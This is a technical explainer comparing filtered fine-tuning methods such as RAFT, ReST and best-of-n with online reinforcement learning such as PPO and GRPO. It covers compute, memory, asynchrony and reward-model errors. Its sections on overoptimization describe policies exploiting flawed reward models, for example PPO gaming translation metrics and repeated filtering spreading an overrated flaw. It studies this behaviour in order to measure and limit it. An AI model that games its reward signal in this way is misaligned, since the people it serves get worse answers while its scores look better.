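Both approaches use compute to generate answers, score them and train on them. Online reinforcement learning repeats all three jobs at every step. Filtered fine-tuning generates and scores each pool of answers only once, however many times developers train on it. It also doesn't need PPO's value network or its *reference network*, a frozen copy of the starting policy that PPO uses to calculate the KL penalty.

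Suppose every network has N parameters. Running a network on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on one token takes about 6N, with 2N to run the network and 4N to compute the gradients. The table gives the total operations for one prompt, divided by the number of tokens in one answer. It assumes that all answers are equally long, that PPO and GRPO train on each answer once, and that filtered fine-tuning makes two passes over the answer it keeps, as RAFT does.

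| Method | Generation | Reward model | Reference network | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one answer | 2N | 2N | 2N | 12N | 18N |
| GRPO, eight answers | 16N | 16N | 16N | 48N | 96N |
| Filtered fine-tuning, best of 8 | 16N | 16N | none | 12N | 44N |
| Filtered fine-tuning, best of 32 | 64N | 64N | none | 12N | 140N |

PPO's 12N for training covers both the policy and the value network. Best-of-32 takes 140N operations per prompt, nearly eight times as many as PPO, and 124N of them are used on answers that the filter rejects. With eight answers per prompt, filtering takes less than half as much computation as GRPO, because GRPO trains on every answer.

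Filtering therefore uses at least as much compute per prompt as PPO. Any savings have to come from reusing answers, simpler use of hardware or fewer failed runs. Once the pool of answers exists, another training run takes 12N of compute, compared with 18N for another PPO run. A developer comparing learning rates would need 6 runs for best-of-8 to use less total compute than PPO, and 22 runs for best-of-32 to do so. The saving applies only within a round, because the next round's answers have to come from a new policy.

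Generation uses hardware less efficiently than scoring or training, which is the main factor this estimate leaves out. A model generates one token at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory for each token. Scoring and training process every token of a finished answer at once, so the GPU does much more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. Generating many answers in parallel narrows the gap, but 2N operations of generation still take longer than 2N operations of scoring.

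The networks also needn't be the same size. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's system for online training, gives the example of a 405-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Scoring then takes almost no compute, and best-of-32 falls to about 76N. The estimate leaves out further PPO passes over a batch, which add 12N each, and RAFT's optional KL penalty, which adds at least 64N to best-of-32 because the starting model has to process all 32 answers. It also leaves out the compute for reading the prompt and for attention to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the answer. A method that uses more compute per prompt can still use less overall if it needs fewer prompts.

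### Why PPO needs more memory

A network takes up much more memory during training than when it is only running. Wu and colleagues count memory equal to four times the size of the weights: one for the weights, one for the gradients and two for the optimizer's running averages. Training also stores intermediate values for each token. A network that is only running needs one copy of its weights, plus a cache of earlier tokens if it is generating text.

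| Method | Networks in training | Networks only running | Memory, in copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 10 |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reference, reward | 6 |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | policy | none | 4 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, at its peak | policy | none | 4 |

For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, each copy takes 14 GB. PPO needs about 140 GB and filtered fine-tuning 56 GB, not counting intermediate values and caches. Online systems that generate on separate GPUs need another copy of the policy on those GPUs.

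Developers can run filtered fine-tuning with one network in GPU memory at a time because its stages are separate. They generate all the answers with the policy and save them to disk, load the reward model in its place to score them, and then reload the policy for training. PPO needs all four networks for every batch. Developers can move some out of GPU memory between uses, as NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner does with the reference network, but swapping networks at every step takes time.

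Memory can also limit the quality of the reward model. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model on eight A40 GPUs with 48 GB each, so they used a 3-billion-parameter one to compare RAFT and PPO. RAFT could have used the larger reward model because it doesn't need to load other models at the same time.

The memory advantage of offline training is smaller against newer methods. GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty needs little more memory than filtered fine-tuning. Very large models are expensive to train either way, but PPO adds to the expense. Wu and colleagues put the minimum for training a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at 512 H100 GPUs.

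### Measured costs in 2023

Dong and colleagues timed RAFT and PPO on the same eight GPUs. They counted a run as finished when the reward had stayed at about the same level for three rounds, and averaged RAFT's times over three runs.

| Method | Rounds | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT, K = 8 | 15–18 | 5 |
| RAFT, K = 16 | 10–12 | 6.05 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 10–12 | 7.05 |
| PPO, fastest setting | | about 8.7 |

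By the estimate above, going from K = 8 to K = 32 should roughly double the computation, even though it takes fewer rounds. The running time rose by only 41%, partly because the time spent loading networks between stages doesn't depend on K, and probably also because larger batches made generation more efficient.

RAFT and PPO weren't compared under the same conditions. RAFT updated every weight, while PPO used LoRA, which needs fewer resources per update but may need more updates, so it's unclear which method this difference favoured. The fastest PPO run also used a KL coefficient of 0.01, while the PPO models that people compared with RAFT used 0.1 and 0.05 and took longer to train.

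Dubois and colleagues got the opposite result with AlpacaFarm. On eight A100 GPUs, their filtering method took around four hours to sample 16 answers to each of 20,000 instructions, or 320,000 answers in all, and less than another hour to fine-tune on the best ones. PPO reached its best performance in under two hours, after 40 to 80 steps of 512 answers, or between 20,000 and 41,000 in all. The PPO model also won more comparisons.

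Different stopping rules probably explain part of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues ran PPO until the reward stopped rising, while Dubois and colleagues counted only the time until the quality of the model's answers peaked, which can happen much earlier.

Gulcehre and colleagues counted samples instead of hours. ReST generated 16 million translations in one Grow stage, a third fewer than PPO's 24 million, but a second stage doubled ReST's total to 32 million, more than PPO's.

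Sample counts also leave out training, which accounts for much of ReST's computation. Each Improve pass ran for 500,000 updates, so four passes took two million. If each update used only eight translations, ReST would have trained on 16 million translations, counting repeats. Training also takes three times as many operations per token as generation. Storing the scores did save computation, particularly if the reward model was larger than the tiny translation network. But ReST still required a lot of computation on larger datasets. For Chinese-to-English translation, one Grow stage produced 890 million translations.

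All these comparisons also depend on the software of the time. PPO can benefit from faster generation, because a system can generate answers with fast inference software and then run the policy on them again to get the gradients. Dong and colleagues had argued that it couldn't, because PPO needs gradients from the same calculation that generates the text. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a library built for generation, was 12 times as fast as a popular training library at generating text with a 7-billion-parameter model, and that the gap grew with model size.

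### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Ordinary online training is *synchronous*, meaning that generation and training alternate. Each training step has to wait for the longest answer in the batch, so GPUs that have finished their share of the work sit idle. Lambert describes this as a common problem when training reasoning models, because one answer can take much longer than the others.

*Asynchronous* reinforcement learning runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. One group of GPUs trains on the last batch of answers while the other generates the next batch with a slightly older copy of the policy. The training data is therefore always slightly out of date, usually one or a few training steps behind the current policy.

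A synchronous step takes as long as generation and training combined, while an asynchronous step takes as long as the slower of the two. Running them asynchronously doesn't automatically halve the time, because the two jobs have to split the GPUs. If generation and training each take 10 seconds on all the GPUs, each will take about 20 seconds on half of them, and the step still lasts 20 seconds. Any speedup has to come from reducing idle time and setting up each group of GPUs for its own job.

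When generation and training share GPUs, both have to fit in the same memory, so the system has to split the network into more pieces. Running them on separate GPUs leaves room for larger pieces and larger batches, and Wu and colleagues prove that this alone is enough for a speedup under mild assumptions. In their synchronous baseline, each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model was split across 64 GPUs. LlamaRL needed 16 for training and 8 for generation, where it stored the weights at a lower, 8-bit precision.

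The table shows the time per step of 2,048 answers, on 256 H100 GPUs for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the largest.

| Model size | Synchronous | LlamaRL, normal precision | LlamaRL, 8-bit generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 22.5 s | 8.9 s | not reported |
| 70 billion | 82.3 s | 26.2 s | 20.7 s |
| 405 billion | 635.8 s | 100.5 s | 59.5 s |

The largest speedup is 10.7 times, but it falls to about 6.3 times without 8-bit generation. Asynchrony doesn't account for all of the remaining speedup, because the baseline had to split the network in the same way for generation and training. HybridFlow, a synchronous system from 2024, already allowed different splits, so a better synchronous baseline would have narrowed the gap. Quality was checked only on the 8-billion-parameter model, which did about as well as its synchronous counterpart on maths.

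Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the effect of overlap more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO on eight H100 GPUs, once with generation and training overlapping and once without. Both runs used one GPU for generation with vLLM and the other seven for training. Overlapping them cut the running time by 38%, and both models won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. On grade-school maths with a 1-billion-parameter model, it cut the time by 41%, from 218 to 129 minutes, and accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 52.2% for the synchronous run. However, the synchronous chatbot run left seven GPUs idle during generation, and the researchers say that well-optimized synchronous software would probably beat their setup.

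Reported speedups for other systems are in the same range. *Relax* (2026) cites a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports a speedup of at least four times on tasks that include maths and preference training, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each speedup is measured against a different baseline, so the figures don't show which system is fastest.

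### The price of stale samples

Training on answers from a policy one step out of date seems to do little harm. In a summarization experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy generate enough answers at a time for 1 to 64 updates. PPO performed about equally well with one and two updates per batch, and steadily worse with more. Online DPO was the most robust to old samples, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones.

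Longer lags make the probability ratios that correct for old samples very uneven. If four answers have ratios of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, the last one dominates the update, and the batch is worth little more than a single answer. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this loss of effective batch size reliably predicts noisy updates in REINFORCE and GRPO. They kept training stable with samples up to 128 steps old by lowering the learning rate when this happened and choosing a baseline that minimizes the noise.

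LlamaRL caps the ratios at a value usually between 2 and 10. Wu and colleagues found that training without any correction was sometimes unstable on more complex data mixtures for both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models.

Systems can also limit the lag. AReaL does not start new answers that would become too old. It also interrupts unfinished answers when new weights arrive and continues them with the updated policy, so several versions of the policy may write parts of one answer. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires recalculating the cache of earlier tokens. The paper's system avoids that work by letting each group of GPUs finish its current small batch before loading new weights. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time spent writing an answer from the time the answer waits for training.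 Its method treats waiting time as the more reliable sign of staleness, and reached peak performance earlier than both synchronous and ordinary asynchronous training.

Generation and training can partly overlap without using answers from an older policy. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts training on finished answers while the policy is still generating others. It reports substantially faster training with comparable results.

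### How much of the offline advantage remains

Filtered fine-tuning still avoids some work that online systems can only reduce, such as sending new weights to the generating GPUs after each update. Wu and colleagues measured this transfer at 112 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model in OpenRLHF, an open-source system, and 1.2 seconds in Meta's LlamaRL. A developer without such specialized software and fast connections between GPUs may therefore save much more by working offline than Meta would.

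Filtering is no longer the only approach that can reuse earlier samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that also does so, and it matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and coding with significantly fewer samples. When Noukhovitch and colleagues reused each batch for two or three updates, their smaller models improved more per sample but moved further from the SFT model for the same win rate.

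Filtering can also work less well with old samples, as it did in the same summarization experiment when the policy was fine-tuned on the better of two answers. This seems to conflict with the evidence from Tang and colleagues and from Tian and colleagues that old samples are harmful mainly when a policy trains on rejected answers. The weak filter may explain the result. By the bound given earlier, one round of best-of-2 selection can account for a KL divergence of at most 0.19, so the policy needs many rounds to improve much. Fewer rounds would limit its improvement even if the old samples did no other harm.

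In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) make a case for offline training. They started with a 32-billion-parameter model that was already strong at maths and had it write eight answers to each of 6,068 hard problems. They removed problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, as well as correct answers that were too long, which left 30,215 answers. They then trained the model on these for 800 steps without generating any more. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 one.

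This is good evidence that one batch of answers can still improve a strong model. More than half of the answers were wrong and the model trained against them, so this isn't a test of filtered fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues also argue that offline training is faster and more stable than GRPO, but they give no running times or failure rates for an online run. They acknowledge that the best answers in the dataset limit what an offline method can learn, and they recommend such methods mainly for refining models that are already good.

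Their more convincing argument is that offline training reduces the computation needed for experiments, which they summarize as "infer once, train many". Separate machines can generate the answers at their own pace, without fast connections to the training machines. Developers can then reuse the stored answers to test different losses and learning rates. By the estimate above, a 27-run search like the one in Chaudhry's test would take 356N operations per prompt on one best-of-8 pool, while 27 GRPO runs with eight answers each would take 2,592N. This saving matters less if the online method works well without a search, as GRPO did in that test.

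## How reward-model errors affect each approach

Both approaches depend on the reward model's scores, so both can lead to overoptimization, where the scores rise while the answers stop improving or get worse. A single round of filtered fine-tuning limits this because it can move the policy only a short distance, but repeated rounds remove that limit. Errors in the size of a score usually affect online reinforcement learning, but they affect filtering by rank only if they change which answer scores highest.

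### Measuring overoptimization

To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

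As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked it with n up to 60,000.

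The formulas imply that quality falls more gradually under PPO, which loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

PPO also needed much more KL divergence to get the same improvement. With best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward, since a policy can change its wording without changing either score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize. This matters less for Tang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL, because they used the same loss online and offline.

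PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher. This is some evidence that PPO isn't inherently worse at coping with a flawed reward model. However, the experiment used best-of-n to choose answers at inference time and didn't fine-tune a policy on them.

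Better reward models delayed the decline. For PPO, α stayed about the same as the proxy reward model grew, while β fell smoothly, so a larger model mainly reduced the later losses. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

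A larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

The KL penalty in the standard objective let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the gold score there, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to PPO's settings, which they mostly left at the defaults. They didn't use the penalty in their other experiments.

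Random errors alone can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly means choosing answers with lucky noise. The share of the expected improvement that is real is

variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, two-thirds of the improvement in the reward model's score is real, and more optimization never makes the answers worse. Answers get worse only if the reward model makes systematic mistakes on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

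### How repeated filtering loses its limit

The KL divergence of best-of-n is the average logarithm of its selection factor, n × F^(n−1), over the selected answers. F is the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower, and log F averages −1/n among the selected answers, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is exact only if answers never tie and no single answer has a substantial probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off below the formula. If the policy already gives its highest-scoring answer half the time, best-of-n can at most double that answer's probability,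 so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,024. The formula is more accurate for long answers, because a policy seldom writes the same long answer twice.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a policy on best-of-32 answers and it learns to imitate them perfectly. In the next round, each of its 32 answers is already as good as the best of 32 from the original policy, so the winner is as good as the best of 32 × 32, or 1,024. The KL divergence from the original policy rises from about 2.5 after the first round to 5.9 after the second.

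Each further round adds log 32, or about 3.5. Eight rounds would bring the total to 26.7, more than the 25 that Xiong and colleagues mention for PPO. Dong and colleagues ran RAFT for 10 to 12 rounds with K = 32. Their policy probably moved less than this calculation suggests, because fine-tuning imitates the selected answers imperfectly, but there is no natural limit on how far a policy can move as rounds are added.

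The next table shows how this can affect a rare mistake. Suppose one in a thousand of the original policy's answers contains a flaw, and the reward model scores these answers above all others.

| Rounds of best-of-32 | Equivalent n | KL divergence | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 32 | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 64% |
| 3 | 32,768 | 9.4 | over 99.9% |

A developer could easily miss the flaw after one round, but after three, almost every answer has it. In Dong and colleagues' early RAFT experiment, filtering spread the use of emoji, which the reward model overvalued.

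The table would be the same however much the reward model overrated the flaw, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. The size of the error matters a lot in the KL-penalized solution, which weights each answer by a factor of exp(reward/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and all the other answers have almost the same score.

| How far the flawed answers score above the rest | Flawed answers, one round of best-of-32 | Flawed answers, KL-penalized solution |
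|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 96% |

One round of filtering protects much better against a huge error but is more affected by a tiny one. A PPO run may stop well short of the exact solution, so the right-hand column shows where training is heading, not what a particular run would produce.

More preference data allows a developer to optimize further, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy learns from M comparisons and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K, its expected gain in true reward is at most

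σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M appears because a policy can only learn which answers are good if they took part in comparisons, and the best of a larger set of normal draws is only slightly better. With 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000), the data limits the gain to 3.9σ. With a million, the limit is 5.4σ, which is only 38% higher.

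On this account, the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, while a looser one risks overoptimization. Each perfectly imitated round of best-of-32 after the first adds log 32 to the divergence, so justifying it would take about 32 times as many comparisons as the round before.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score each could produce. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact shape is less certain, since log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The pattern was similar when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

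These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers that imitates the KL-penalized solution. They involved no policy training or human labels, so the rule about extra rounds of filtering is still a prediction.

### What happened with human judges

ReST provides some direct evidence about repeated filtering. Gulcehre and colleagues had human raters score each translation in a pair from 0 to 6, with one from the SFT model and the other from a version of ReST. Every version of ReST scored higher than the SFT model. A second Grow stage raised reward scores further, but the raters gave the highest scores to a version with only one. They also gave high scores to a version with a KL penalty and a learned value function.

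Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the translations used to train the reward model. The calculation for repeated best-of-n predicts such a loss of reliability. When they applied best-of-200 sampling to a policy after three Improve passes, the selected translations got the maximum possible reward, higher than the human translations in the dataset. At that point, the developers could no longer use the reward model to tell whether the translations were improving.

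The results still favour modest amounts of filtering, since people preferred all the filtered policies to SFT. They don't show whether filtering is safer than PPO, because the human comparison didn't include PPO. However, Gulcehre and colleagues noticed that PPO quickly learned to exploit two other automatic measures of translation quality when they used those measures as rewards, while ReST improved its scores on both.

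In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found that inconsistent labels make overoptimization much easier to trigger. They compared human labels with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and labels from 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts. They also reversed 25% of the 13 annotators' labels at random.

The single GPT-4 annotator agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it was much more consistent than people. Its labels differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy group.

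With human labels and with the noisy group, win rates rose and then fell as the researchers optimized harder with PPO, best-of-n or filtered fine-tuning. With the single simulated annotator, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO, whereas PPO did better with human labels. A developer who tested these methods only with a consistent simulated judge could therefore choose the wrong method and train for too long. Further tests suggested that random label reversals alone could cause overoptimization, although the effect was strongest when the researchers combined reversals with the 13 annotators.

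In this comparison, the same GPT-4 prompt supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so a policy that exploited the prompt's quirks would have kept winning. When people judged the results instead, the PPO policy trained on the single annotator's labels won 50% of comparisons, compared with 43% for the policy trained on the noisy simulated labels and 55% for the one trained on human labels. Human labels were noisy too, but they came from the people whose preferences the researchers wanted to satisfy.

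Overoptimization can occur without label noise. In Gao and colleagues' study, policies got worse even though the gold labels contained no random errors. That study optimized much harder than Dubois and colleagues did, using best-of-n sampling up to n = 60,000 rather than 1,024. Noisy labels most likely make the decline start after less optimization.

### What "accurate" should mean

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. This measure weights every pair equally and ignores how far apart the scores are. Accuracy also depends on where the answers come from, so a reward model can be accurate on a benchmark's pairs and much less accurate on pairs the policy generates during training.

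Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train Google's fairly small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They saved reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness at different points in training, which gave them a range of accuracies to compare. For all three qualities, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy.

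The evidence that less accurate reward models produce better policies is weak. The separate reward models that scored the policies were only 70% accurate for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness, barely better than the most accurate ones used in training (69%, 77% and 70%). Chance may also have favoured moderately accurate models. When many of them are compared with the single most accurate one, one of the many is likely to come first even if accuracy makes no difference. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting by the most accurate models, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

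Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a better explanation of how an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. If it gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, online reinforcement learning gets almost no signal about which to make more likely. They call the spread of these scores the *reward variance*. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

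1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Since accuracy depends only on ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model can still have arbitrarily small variance, which makes training arbitrarily slow. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that distinguishes well between one policy's answers may give almost identical scores to another's.

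To test this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label training data for several proxies. Some proxies were trained on the policy's own answers, some on answers from a public dataset and some on a mixture. They also made a copy of the true reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave the answers more similar scores. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale before measuring their variance.

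| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

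In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was trained with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did.

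The proxies' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. The proxy trained only on the dataset's answers scored well on them but trained the policy poorly, because it was the least accurate on the answers the policy generated. In a separate experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

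After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance alone and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from seven rewards, one of which the researchers had deliberately compressed. Variance doesn't fully explain Chen and colleagues' results either. For relevance and completeness, their best reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones, but for factuality they gave less varied scores.

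### Does reward variance matter to filtering?

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n sampling. They leave methods such as RAFT and ReST for future work, but the way those methods select answers partly determines how reward-model errors affect them.

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. REINFORCE with the average score as its baseline gives them weights of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If the reward model compresses the differences a hundredfold, the scores become 0.497, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.503, and the weights shrink a hundredfold too. RAFT trains only on the highest-scoring answer, with the same weight in both cases.

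Thresholds are less reliable because a single threshold tends to select easy prompts, and more so when scores vary little within each prompt. For example, if the answers to an easy prompt all score about 0.85 and those to a hard one about 0.55, a threshold of 0.7 keeps every answer to the easy prompt and none to the hard one. The policy then learns nothing about which answers are better. Setting a separate percentile threshold for each prompt avoids this.

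Methods that use exp(score/β), such as reward weighting and RSO, depend on the spread of the scores. Compressing the scores a hundredfold has the same effect as making β a hundred times larger, so they treat all the answers almost equally.

Some online methods also avoid the problem. The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives the four answers the same weights before and after compression. But if the policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, the best-scoring one is mostly the one that the reward model's error favors most, and neither rescaling nor ranking can correct that. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also applied to GRPO, so rescaling may not remove every effect of low variance.

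Filtering has a different weakness because it uses only the top-ranked answers. Suppose a reward model ranks 32 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 31 of the 496 pairs wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 94%, but best-of-32 selects the worst answer every time. GRPO would also make that answer more likely, but it would learn from the correctly ranked answers too.

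Learning which answer is best may take less data than learning the right score for every answer. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* analyzes how many preference comparisons each task needs to get within ε of the best possible result. The number is proportional to 1/ε for recovering the whole KL-penalized policy and to log(1/ε) for finding the top answer. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the first number by 100 but only doubles the second.

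This would suit filtering, but the proof assumes that the best answer to every prompt is better than all the others by at least some fixed amount. For open-ended requests, a policy can usually write many answers that are almost equally good. The result also concerns the best of all possible answers, while a filter can only choose from the answers the policy sampled.

### Benchmarks for reward models

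Reward models' benchmark scores seem to predict their success at best-of-n better than their success at online reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger improvements when used for best-of-n with a 13-billion-parameter policy, on both code and maths.

For RLHF, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the strongest reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used reward-model benchmark, tended to produce worse policies. Because these models differ little in accuracy, their other differences have more influence on the correlation, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

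*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested the same reward models with both PPO and best-of-n. Those that came from a different model family than the policy, or were trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but fell behind in PPO. Among six reward models that matched the policy and its prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. A higher benchmark score therefore made little difference in PPO once a reward model was reasonably good and suited the policy.

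A likely reason is that best-of-n uses the reward model only to score answers from a fixed policy, while PPO keeps producing new kinds of answers and exploits the reward model's errors in scoring them. One round of filtered fine-tuning also scores answers from a fixed policy, so a reward-model benchmark should predict its results better than PPO's. Each further round changes the answers, so developers have more reason to test the reward model on answers from the latest policy.

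### Fresh human labels

The most direct way to fix an outdated reward model is to collect human labels on the current policy's answers and retrain it. In the rare-flaw example, labelers would see the flaw about once in 1,000 of the original policy's answers, but about 32 times in 1,000 after one round of best-of-32. The reward model could then learn to penalize the flaw before the next round spread it further. Gulcehre and colleagues suggested collecting new labels and retraining between Grow stages, but didn't try it.

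Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for PPO using their formula. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold score after the last stage is higher than it would have been with one reward model by

β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of stages, k, adds 0.69 × β × d. The estimate can't hold for very large k, because it implies that 100 stages, each run to its own peak, would give 100 times the improvement of one. Fresh labels also don't reduce the random noise in the scores, which is part of α.

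Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested a much more frequent schedule at Google DeepMind, updating the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 new preference labels. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate an offline baseline reached with 200,000.

The method also chooses which answers to compare. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. The method selects for labeling the pair on which these predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The reward model would learn little from a comparison of "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", so the method selected "positive" and "Neutral".

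Earlier online methods tended to collapse after a while. Adding a small positive number to the weight of every answer in the policy update prevented this, because training then raised probabilities slightly more than it lowered them. This makes the update a little more like filtered fine-tuning, which only raises the probabilities of the answers it trains on.

The result is strong evidence for collecting labels as training proceeds, but it provides little evidence about whether to use online reinforcement learning or filtering, because both methods were online by the definition used here. The "offline" baseline had a fixed reward model, trained on labels for the original policy's answers, but its policy still learned from new answers it generated during training.

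The baseline also differed from the online methods in how it trained the policy, not only in its labels. It used random pairs of answers, while the online methods also used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore have come from the online methods' stronger policy training.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human feedback, supplied all the labels and evaluated the final answers. Simulated labels let the researchers run the experiment at this scale, but a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's errors would still have scored well. Asghari and colleagues extrapolated the paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, by fitting curves to the win rates and extending them to a million labels for their method and a billion for the baseline, although they had only 200,000 training prompts.

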